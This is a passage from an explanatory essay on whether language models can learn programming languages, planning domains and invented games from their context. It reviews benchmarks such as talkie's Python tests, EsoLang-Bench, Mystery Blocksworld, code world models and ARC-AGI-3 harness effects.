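Under pass@100, a model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting credit for a problem, and one that is right once in 1,000 tries has a chance of nearly 10%. This makes pass@100 good for detecting the first signs of an ability, but a poor guide to how reliable a model would be in use.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct answers were all either simple one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to a function in the prompt. The results chart only goes up to 25%, so even the web-trained models probably solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. Both models in a pair received the examples, so the comparison gives the gap G but not S.

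### The rotation-cipher solution

The most impressive answer Levine and colleagues describe is to a problem about a rotation cipher. The prompt includes a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model has to write the decoding function.

Python represents each character by a number, and "a" is 97. To encode "x", which is 120, the function in the prompt adds 5 and subtracts 97, which gives 28. It then takes the remainder after dividing by 26, so letters near the end of the alphabet wrap around to the beginning. The remainder is 2, and adding 97 gives 99, the number for "c".

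talkie copied this function and changed the plus sign in front of the 5 to a minus. To decode "c", its version calculates 99 − 5 − 97 = −3. Python gives the remainder of −3 after division by 26 as 23, and 23 + 97 is 120, which is "x" again. In the language C, the remainder would be −3 and the answer would be the symbol "^". So talkie's solution depends on a convention of Python that the encoding function never uses, and the model may simply have been lucky.

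Levine and colleagues think the answer suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That is plausible, because people wrote about ciphers long before 1930, and "encode" and "decode" in the function names are a strong hint about what to do. The model could have recognised from ordinary English that it had to reverse something.

However, a model could also get a correct answer within 100 tries by guessing. Suppose it copies the encoding function and makes one change at random from 30 plausible ones, only one of which is correct. It would be right on about 3% of tries, but would have a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries. Ruling this out would require knowing how often talkie made the correct change compared with similar wrong ones, such as reversing the other plus sign.

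### Reasons to be cautious about the talkie result

The test may underestimate what a model can learn in context, and one reason is the quality of talkie's training text. Levine and colleagues had to transcribe printed pages with software, which made many mistakes. In their experiments, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin was trained with the same amount of compute, but its text was digital to begin with.

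The two collections of text also cover different subjects, and talkie-lm says on its software page that the models should be compared with care for this reason. talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and work with numbers, so a general weakness probably doesn't explain most of its trouble with Python. But it isn't a strong model. Luo and colleagues found that it scored 55.8% on ARC-Easy, not far above the 50.8% of the largest version of GPT-2.

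Leakage would have the opposite effect, making talkie look like a better learner than it is. The model knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If text about the late 1940s got past the filter, text about early computers may have too. Little Python probably got through, since the correct answers were so simple, but GPT-2's French shows how much a model can learn from a small amount of stray text.

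Talkie's context window was also very short. The page for a converted copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists a window of 2,048 tokens, or about three pages of text. That is enough room for a few functions but not for a textbook like the Kalamang grammar, which is nearly 50 times as long.

Without a textbook, talkie had to infer what every symbol meant from a handful of programs. A person from 1930 would also struggle to learn Python that way. The result is therefore evidence about learning from a few examples, but hardly any evidence about learning from instruction. Explanations might still have helped talkie, despite the results of the Kalamang experiments. A translator needs thousands of words, which examples can supply, whereas Python has only a few dozen keywords, with precise meanings that a short explanation can state.

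Further training on code worked much better than a short prompt. A developer fine-tuned talkie for software engineering, and the resulting model solved 4.48% of tasks on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a test based on problems in real software projects, according to Featherless' *talkie 1930 coder* page. The same developer also fine-tuned talkie's twin, which solved 5.75%, according to Featherless' *talkie web coder* page. With reported margins of 0.69 and 1.04 points, the difference could easily be due to chance. Differences are hard to see when both scores are so low, but text from before 1931 seems to have given talkie a usable foundation for learning to program. In the HumanEval test, it may mostly have lacked enough material about programming.

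Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger vintage model, comparable to GPT-3, in summer 2026. In mid-September, their page still described it as forthcoming, so it had probably not been released.

### Documentation for unfamiliar programming languages

Leading models know programming well, so a language they have rarely seen tests whether they can learn the rest from documentation. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change its contents. Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid of characters. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything by combining a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs look like the scripts of plays. GitHub has about 340 times as many projects labelled Python as Brainfuck,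 and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

The test uses the same 80 problems for every language, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. A solution counts only if it passes all six checks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript, so they already knew how to solve them. For the strange languages, the prompt always included full documentation. These are the best scores that any of the models achieved, in percent:

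| Language | Documentation only | With three example programs | With up to five attempts and feedback from running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 got the top score by solving nine problems, all from the easiest 20. No model solved any of the other 60 problems in any of these languages. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 points from three examples. That matches the change in the best scores, but the average gain across all five models was only about 0.25 points. The failures were not just bad luck. With eight tries per problem and only the documentation, GPT-5.4 rose from 5.0% to 8.8% on Befunge-98, and the models still solved almost nothing in Whitespace, Unlambda or Shakespeare.

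GPT-5.4 made different mistakes in different programming languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs broke the language's rules and couldn't run. For example, it often put visible characters in its Whitespace programs, where only invisible ones have meaning. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote valid code based on roughly the right algorithm, but made mistakes implementing it, such as moving one cell too far along the memory.

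Sharma and Chopra attribute this pattern to how rare the languages are, but their counts fit that explanation only loosely. GitHub has 125 projects labelled Whitespace and 86 labelled Befunge-98, yet the models solved no problems in Whitespace and did best in Befunge-98. The design of a language must also matter. Even an experienced programmer with good documentation would find it hard to write a classical algorithm in Brainfuck, and a twin trained on as much Brainfuck as Python might still score far below 100%. The 89-point gap between Python and the best result in these languages therefore overstates the effect of missing training data. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

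### What general programming knowledge contributes

Context helps more when the new language resembles one the model knows. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Wang and colleagues, examples in the context raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a terse language based on Python. Sharma and Chopra attribute the gain to the models' knowledge of Python. A model that knows Python has to learn mostly new names for familiar operations. In Brainfuck, it has to build those operations from much simpler ones, and a few examples don't give it enough practice.

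These experiments can't show how a model with no programming in its pretraining would do, because the models that failed at Brainfuck had already learned about loops, variables and algorithms. A vintage model would have to learn all of that from its context as well. But Python is much easier to learn than Brainfuck, so a large vintage model with a good Python textbook could score higher than these models did on EsoLang-Bench.

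General programming knowledge can also help a model avoid writing Brainfuck by hand. A model that could run Python might write a program that translates simple instructions into Brainfuck, check that it works, and use it to solve the problems. A model that had never learned to program would first have to learn how to build the translator. Sharma and Chopra didn't let the models use outside tools beyond the feedback from running their programs.

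## Testing planning when the rules of the domain are in the prompt

The complete rules of a simple planning domain fit on half a page, so researchers can put them all in the prompt, ask the model for a plan, and use software to check whether the plan works. The score then depends on the actions the model chose, as it should in a fair test of planning.

### A planning problem with three blocks

In classical planning, a state is a list of the facts that are true at some moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A problem consists of the available actions, an initial state and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. If a state *s* contains all the preconditions of an action, taking that action gives

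new state = (*s* − facts the action makes false) ∪ facts the action makes true

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. It has four actions, and a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
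| Put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, give a small instance with three blocks. Block A is on B, and C is on the table beside them. The goal is to have C on B and A on C. Here is that problem next to a copy in which invented nonsense words replace all the names:

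| | Original names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | A on B, B on table, C on table, A clear, C clear, hand empty | tor k7 m2, dax m2, dax p9, wug k7, wug p9, fep |
| Goal | C on B, A on C | tor p9 m2, tor k7 p9 |
| Preconditions of one action | Stack x on y: holding x, y clear | rell x y: mip x, wug y |
| Plan | Unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C, stack C on B, pick up A, stack A on C | quv k7 m2, lom k7, zib p9, rell p9 m2, zib k7, rell k7 p9 |

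Anyone who has handled blocks can see that A is in the way, but in the renamed version a reader has to work backwards through the rules. The goal "tor p9 m2" requires the action "rell p9 m2", which requires the fact "wug m2". The initial state doesn't include that fact, and the only way to get it is "quv k7 m2".

Both versions are equally easy for a program that searches through sequences of actions, because it doesn't use the names' meanings. If a language model does much worse on the renamed version, it was probably relying on what it had learned about blocks in pretraining. The two versions are a little like a twin and a restricted model that both have the rules in the prompt, so the difference in score is a rough estimate of G. The estimate can be too low, because a model that recognises Blocksworld under its new names can still use what it learned about the domain in pretraining, or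 too high, because nonsense strings are harder to keep track of even for someone who has learned the rules.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, makes this comparison. Its domains include Blocksworld and Logistics, which is about moving packages. It also has renamed versions of both, some with misleading words and some with random strings. The renamed blocks domain is called Mystery Blocksworld. The idea goes back to Drew McDermott, who disguised a domain for a 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs were general.

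The 600 Blocksworld problems were easy, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of them with the original names, one with misleading names and none with random names. When the researchers wrote the problems in a formal planning language instead of English, GPT-4 solved 106 with the original names and three with misleading names.

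Some models failed because they followed their training instead of the prompt. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model that had learned to plan in ordinary Blocksworld and then scored 0% on a renamed version. It mostly answered with the original actions instead of the ones listed in the prompt. A model that had never learned the original actions couldn't have made this mistake, and the same is true of mistakes on the altered definitions in CL-bench.

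The first large improvement came with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems, 52.8% when the names were misleading, and 37.3% when they were random. Changing the names in Logistics lowered its score from 94% to 52%. Ordinary planning software was still far ahead. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1 took an average of 82 seconds per Mystery Blocksworld problem, while Fast Downward, a classical planner, took about a quarter of a second and solved all 600.

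### Frontier models against classical planners

The problems in PlanBench are now too easy to separate the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some need plans of over 1,000 steps, and the Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks. Each prompt contained the formal rules of the domain, the problem, a checklist of common mistakes, and one solved example from each of two other domains. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

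The table combines these results with those for GPT-4 and o1-preview on PlanBench. All scores for renamed versions are for random names. The tests differ so much in difficulty that only the last column can be compared across them, and only roughly.

| Model | Test | Original names (%) | Random names (%) | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench | 35 | 0 | 100% |
| o1-preview | PlanBench | 98 | 37 | 62% |
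| GPT-3.5 | Competition domains | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Competition domains | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Competition domains | 44 | 26 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition domains | 45 | 39 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | Competition domains | 57 | 42 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Competition domains | 65 | 56 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Competition domains | 68 | 64 | 6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) solved 245 problems with the original names and 231 with random ones. The best classical planner in the comparison, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The planner ran on a single processor core and often needed only seconds, whereas the language models used large clusters of specialised chips. Developers have since released stronger models, so the loss from renaming may now be even smaller.

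Corrêa and colleagues could also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, which showed that the model often identified the domain from its structure alone. For example, it noticed that objects pushed around a grid looked like Sokoban, a well-known puzzle. It recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport in this way, but never the other four domains. It lost 7 of 104 solved problems (about 7%) in the domains it recognised and 7 of 141 (5%) in those it didn't. If recognition explained its success, the loss should have been much greater in the domains it didn't recognise. A model might still benefit from familiarity that it doesn't mention in its reasoning, but these results make it unlikely that Gemini 3.1 Pro was mainly recalling solutions.

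Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell only slightly on the renamed problems, partly because it wrote far more reasoning for them, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This is a measurable example of the weak bound, since the model did nearly as well but needed more reasoning to do so. The limit itself may have caused some of the failures.

Other models still do much worse when names are changed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in small Blocksworld problems. The tested model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no names changed to 40.0% with all changed. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. It was probably not among the strongest models available, since o1-preview had solved nearly all problems of similar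 length two years earlier.

### What example plans add

A prompt can also include solved problems from the same domain. Bohnet and colleagues gave models between one and several hundred such examples. In Blocksworld with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 35% with one example to about 48% with 40, and more examples did not help. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and reached 43% with 200. In Mini-Grid, where a robot has to find its way through rooms and collect keys, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving and reached 77% with 400 examples.

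For one smaller model, Gemini 1.0 S, they also compared examples in the context with fine-tuning on solved problems. These are its scores when all the examples and training problems had three to seven blocks:

| | Tested on 3–7 blocks (%) | Tested on 8–9 blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 70 examples in the prompt | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 96.3 | 81.6 |

Going from one example to 70 raised the score from 3.7% to 12.4%. Fine-tuning raised it to 96.3%, so the extra examples provided only about 9% of the improvement that fine-tuning did. The comparison favours fine-tuning, because Bohnet and colleagues had set aside 25,500 Blocksworld problems for training and no prompt could hold that many. But it fits the earlier suggestion that practised skill is hard to supply through context. Fine-tuning worked less well when the test problems were larger than the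 training problems. On problems with 8 to 20 blocks, the model trained on smaller ones scored 34%, while a copy trained on problems of that size scored 67%.

Easy examples worked better than hard ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 36% of problems with eight or nine blocks when given 70 examples with three to seven blocks, but only 18% when given 70 examples with eight or nine blocks. A restricted model may therefore learn more from easier examples than from ones as hard as the problem it has to solve.

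Bohnet and colleagues' prompts showed problems and their solutions without explaining what the actions do, so a model had to know the rules of Blocksworld already or infer them from the examples. Bohnet and colleagues list renamed actions and entirely new domains as further kinds of generalisation but didn't test them, so their results don't show how much example plans would help with a domain missing from pretraining. Corrêa and colleagues instead stated the rules in full and took both example plans from other domains. GPT-5 and the Gemini models did well, which suggests that recent models need few solved examples if they have complete rules.

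### Turning a description into a world model

A model can translate the description of a domain into a formal world model and let a general search algorithm use it to find the plan. AlphaZero divided the work similarly, with programmers supplying the rules as exact code.

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, did this with GPT-4 and PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which researchers write actions as lists of preconditions and effects. They covered 41 actions in three domains: a household robot with one arm, Logistics, and changing a tyre. Their method has five steps:

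1. GPT-4 reads instructions, one or two example actions from Blocksworld, a description of the domain, and a description of one action. It writes that action in PDDL and defines any new facts it needs, such as whether an appliance is on.
2. It repeats this for each action, reusing facts it has already defined. It then goes through all the actions again, because a fact defined for a late action may belong in an earlier one. For instance, it might not consider that a cupboard can be closed until it gets to the action of opening one.
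3. A program checks the syntax, and GPT-4 translates the rules back into English so that a person who doesn't know PDDL can look for mistakes. GPT-4 then corrects its rules in response to comments in plain English.
4. GPT-4 translates the user's request into a formal goal.
5. Fast Downward searches for a plan.

Before correction, the rules contained 59 errors, only three of them in syntax. The others were mostly missing preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4's rule for picking up an object did not account for the possibility that something else was stacked on top of it. GPT-3.5-Turbo made over 350 errors and could not fix them all when told about them.

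Guan and colleagues then compared three ways of planning on 48 tasks, using the corrected rules:

| Method | Household (%) | Logistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans alone | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4 plans, and a program reports broken rules up to eight times | 48 | 33 |
| Fast Downward plans | 95 | 100 |

GPT-4 was much better at describing what actions do than at putting them in order. Search made up for its weakness at ordering, and the few failures came from mistranslated goals. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) also found that some of the twenty models it tested could write missing actions for a PDDL domain.

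The high scores depend on knowledge that GPT-4 and the researchers already had. GPT-4 can fill in sensible preconditions for an action described only as letting the robot heat food in a microwave, because it read about microwaves in pretraining. A model whose training data left out the domain couldn't fill in such gaps. The corrections came from people who knew what the rules should be, and fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 comments. A novice who relied on the model to understand the domain wouldn't know what to correct.

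### Results on newly invented games

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, replaced the human corrector with automatic tests. Their system first plays five complete games with random legal moves and records them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the rules and the recordings and writes a Python program that simulates the game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a program must supply the legal moves, the state that follows each move, whose turn it is, the final rewards, and what each player can see.

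Software turns every recorded move into a test of whether the program predicts the same result. Any failed test goes back to Gemini, which revises the program until all the tests pass or Gemini has used 500 attempts. Monte Carlo tree search then plans with the finished program, running 1,000 simulations before each move.

Lehrach and colleagues tried this on ten games, including four they had invented so that Gemini couldn't have read about them. Their main comparison was with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly from the same rules and recordings. They also played against the same search method using the true rules of the game. These are the combined results of 200 games in each pairing:

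| Invented game | Accuracy of the program on new moves | Wins and losses against Gemini | Wins and losses against search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 100% | 182 and 17 | 125 and 75 |
| Generalised chess | 100% | 200 and 0 | 67 and 60 |
| Quadranto | 100% | 166 and 26 | 17 and 10 |
| Hand of War | 98% | 68 and 118 | 51 and 133 |

The rest were draws. In the first three games, planning with the program worked about as well as planning with the true rules, so the text and a few recordings gave the search all the knowledge of the rules it needed. This is good evidence against the strict bound. The wins over Gemini are less informative than they look, because 189 of Gemini's 200 losses in generalised chess were forfeits for making an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one. The players didn't receive a list of legal moves. But in generalised tic-tac-toe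 nobody forfeited, and the advantage of searching was still large.

In this experiment, complicated rules were a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar ones. Gemini's worst program was for gin rummy, an old card game with complicated scoring. Gemini used all 500 attempts, and the resulting program was right on only about 75% of new moves. However, two of the invented games are variants of chess and tic-tac-toe, so Gemini's knowledge of those games probably helped it write the code.

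Like AlphaZero, the search needed a way to judge positions. Lehrach and colleagues usually had it play out random games from each new position, and they also asked Gemini to write functions that estimate who is winning. These functions improved play only in generalised tic-tac-toe and a bargaining game. Random playouts were good enough against another program that also used them, but they are a poor substitute for judgement learned from millions of positions.

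### How a wrong rule spoils a plan

Suppose a model translates the rules of Blocksworld correctly but omits "y clear" from the preconditions for stacking x on y. In the three-block problem, the search can now find a plan with four steps instead of six: pick up C, stack C on B, unstack A from B, stack A on C. This plan reaches the goal under the faulty rules, but under the real rules the second step fails because A is still on B. The search found the faulty plan because it looks for short routes to the goal, and the missing precondition made a shorter one available.

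A single error can therefore do more damage in planning than in answering questions. In Hand of War, for example, the program predicted 98% of new moves correctly, but it won only 66 of 200 games and lost 119 against a player that moved at random. Of its 118 losses to Gemini, 50 were forfeits. The cause is probably the part of the program that works out which cards the opponent might hold. When Gemini wrote that part differently, the accuracy on moves was almost the same, but the system won 122 games against the random player and lost 52.

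A test on sampled games can miss such an error altogether. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a single-author preprint, studied this with a small chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board. He added a rule that if the game reaches 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. If a rule decides a share *r* of random games, the chance that *N* recorded games contain no example of it is

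(1 − *r*)^*N*

With *r* = 0.0253 and 40 games, this is about 36%. It would take 180 games to bring it below 1%.

Aguilar Martín had a version of GPT-5.4 write programs from rules that left out the tiebreak. Nine of the 20 programs passed every test, all in runs where the recordings happened not to include a tiebreak. Against search that used the true rules, they scored 34.5%, counting draws as half a win. Equal opponents scored about 50%, and programs written from the complete rules scored 47%.

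More recordings didn't help the model discover the missing rule, and the programs failed the tests even when the recordings included examples of it. When Aguilar Martín withheld all the rules, no program passed for the chess-like game or for Trike, another unusual board game. Two of five passed for a form of tic-tac-toe that the model already knew something about. He concludes that the model translates rules instead of inferring them. That may be too general, since he tested one family of models on a few games, but the results suggest that a restricted model would depend heavily on whoever wrote its instructions.

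### Missing a domain and missing the ability to plan

All the models in these experiments had learned to plan before they read the rules. Their pretraining data contained puzzles, schedules, recipes, computer programs and probably a good deal of PDDL, and the best models had further training in reasoning. Renaming the blocks or inventing a game removes the model's knowledge of one domain but not its general planning ability. The experiments therefore show that a model that can already plan can learn a new domain from context, but not that a model can learn to plan from context.

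The older models' results suggest that a model can't easily learn to plan from the prompt alone. GPT-3.5 had the same complete rules and example plans as GPT-5 and solved no problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with the original names and none with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved probably because it was trained on problems that require reasoning, which changed its weights. All the models were given the same rules, so the difference in their results must come from what they had learned before they saw the prompt.

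An external search algorithm leaves the model less planning to do, but the model must be able to write a formal description of the domain. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned PDDL and Python in pretraining. The talkie model with a 1930 cutoff could barely add two numbers in Python, so it couldn't have written a simulator, even for a card game whose rules it knew well. A model that lacks only one branch of biology would still have these skills.

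Filtering one subject out of the training data probably leaves most of a model's planning ability intact. These experiments show that a model can apply that ability to an unfamiliar domain when the prompt includes the rules. None of the experiments was designed to limit planning itself.

### Objections about short plans and complete rules

Corrêa and colleagues found that several models wrote valid plans of over 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5. PlanBench's solutions had at most 16 steps, so it was fair to object that they were too short to show how models would handle real projects, but the longer plans weaken that objection. A model with an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step would get through 200 steps about 13% of the time and 1,729 steps practically never. The best models must have been much more reliable than that on the problems they solved.

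However, a long plan can repeat the same few steps. GPT-5's longest plan was for Miconic, where an elevator collects passengers and takes them to their floors. A planner can deal with the passengers one at a time, so it rarely has to plan far ahead. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems with the original names, and the best classical planner solved 22. In Rovers, where several vehicles must divide up scientific tasks, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. The models seem to cope with length better than with steps that constrain each other. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however long, and finding the shortest one is harder.

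A more serious objection is that the prompt stated all the rules. In these domains, every action has a known and certain effect, and the planner can see the whole state. Nobody could write down rules like that for treating a patient or negotiating a contract. One possible reply is that many useful domains do have explicit rules, such as tax law, warehouse logistics and most software, and that a plan only needs a model of the parts of the world it involves.

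That reply is right, but it doesn't help a restricted model decide which parts those are. Guan and colleagues' household robot worked because people found the missing preconditions, and Aguilar Martín's programs lost because nobody told the model about one rule. An otherwise identical model that had learned the domain in pretraining might notice such a gap and fill it from memory, while the restricted model would have to try the plan and see where it fails.

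## Testing whether a model can learn a domain by acting in it and keep what it learned

Most real domains have some rules that nobody has written down, so a model has to work them out by acting and watching what happens. A deployed language model can learn only from the record of its actions in its context. When that record no longer fits in the context, the software around the model has to keep what the model learned in some other form.

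### Training a model to improve with fixed weights

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Normally, a training procedure adjusts the program's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. During in-context reinforcement learning, the weights stay fixed, and the program improves because its context contains its earlier actions and rewards.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues trained transformers to do this in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). The method has three steps:

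1. An ordinary reinforcement learning program learns many related tasks, each from scratch. The researchers record everything it does, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
2. They train a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Its context covers several attempts in a row, so it includes the learner's progress.
3. They freeze the transformer and give it a new task. It chooses the actions itself, and its own attempts and rewards fill the context.

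To predict well in the second step, the transformer has to infer from past rewards how the learner will change its behavior. The same inference makes the transformer improve when its context contains its own attempts. In one task, it had to find an invisible goal in a room of 81 squares. It searched at first, then returned to the goal more directly once its context contained a reward. Transformers trained only on records of agents that had already mastered the task didn't learn to search, because those agents go straight to the goal.

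DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) acquired a similar ability through reinforcement learning on a vast number of generated tasks. The tasks take place in a simulated 3D world with partly hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent gets several tries at each task and can remember earlier ones. After training, it learned new tasks in this world within a few tries, about as quickly as human players.

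Both projects tested their agents on new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. Laskin and colleagues did include one shift, in a game with ten levers, where the best levers were mostly odd-numbered in training and mostly even-numbered in the test. The transformer still found them. A different kind of game would be a much bigger change, and the experiments with linear functions suggest that performance would fall steeply, since transformers failed there when new tasks had too little in common with their training tasks. Training gave these agents a way of learning that probably works only in a limited family of tasks. A large language model has trained on a far wider range, so it is harder to define the family of tasks it can learn in context.

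### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that tests this kind of learning in language models, and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and offers up to seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves between turns. The prompt says only that the model is playing a game and should try to win, so the model has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the model had to learn in earlier ones.

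The designers wanted games that no player could solve from memory. They rejected a new game if one program that solved both it and an existing game was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also left out letters, numbers and pictures of real things. A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can rotate, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. The 110 hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

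The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept the game if at least two of them finished every level, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all. The score also depends on efficiency. For each completed level it is

(human baseline actions / model's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%, where the baseline is roughly the median for the people who finished that level. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. A model that finishes everything with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

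### Scores from March to September 2026

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the hidden games, 0.50%. The first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the total, or about 5%, so the model must have failed most of the first levels or taken far too many actions to complete them. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, scored 30.16%, according to Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents and quotes the figure for comparison with its own result.

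ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and memory during a task. The Standard harness treats every developer's models alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets long.

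| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Only the Standard score is comparable with the earlier scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures come from different harnesses.

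With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But it cost much more than a human tester. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

### How the harness affects learning

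The difference in scores between the harnesses can't come from pretraining, because the same model played the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, suggests a reason. OpenAI looked at why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, a screen takes 4,096, so the context had room for about 42 screens, while a level can take hundreds of moves.

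OpenAI then let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes the model's older history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

One odd result in the table fits this explanation. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. The harness carries the model's whole visible reply into the next turn, so a model that writes its reasoning in the reply instead of in private may retain more of it.

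A low score in an unfamiliar environment can therefore mean that the model never understood it, or that it understood and then lost its conclusions. Someone who tested a restricted model on a harness like the official one could badly underestimate what it can learn by acting. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. By that standard, 62.7% on harder games is a strong result, even with poor memory.

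### New rules built from familiar ideas

The foundation's paper argues that reasoning models do well only where pretraining covered enough knowledge of the domain and where the model gets exact feedback on whether it succeeded. The later rise from 0.50% doesn't refute this, although it looks like strong evidence that models can learn a domain missing from their training data. The games were designed to need hardly any knowledge, and like most invented games, they have new rules but familiar parts, such as rotating shapes, limited fuel and moving patrols.

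The same is true of OpenAI's example of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, but it is a sequel to a game people have written about for years. A model whose training data left out medicine might do just as well at either game, and that would be little evidence of whether it could learn medicine by treating patients. To make games a missing domain, a developer would have to remove writing about games from the training data, and perhaps also much of the writing about moving things around.

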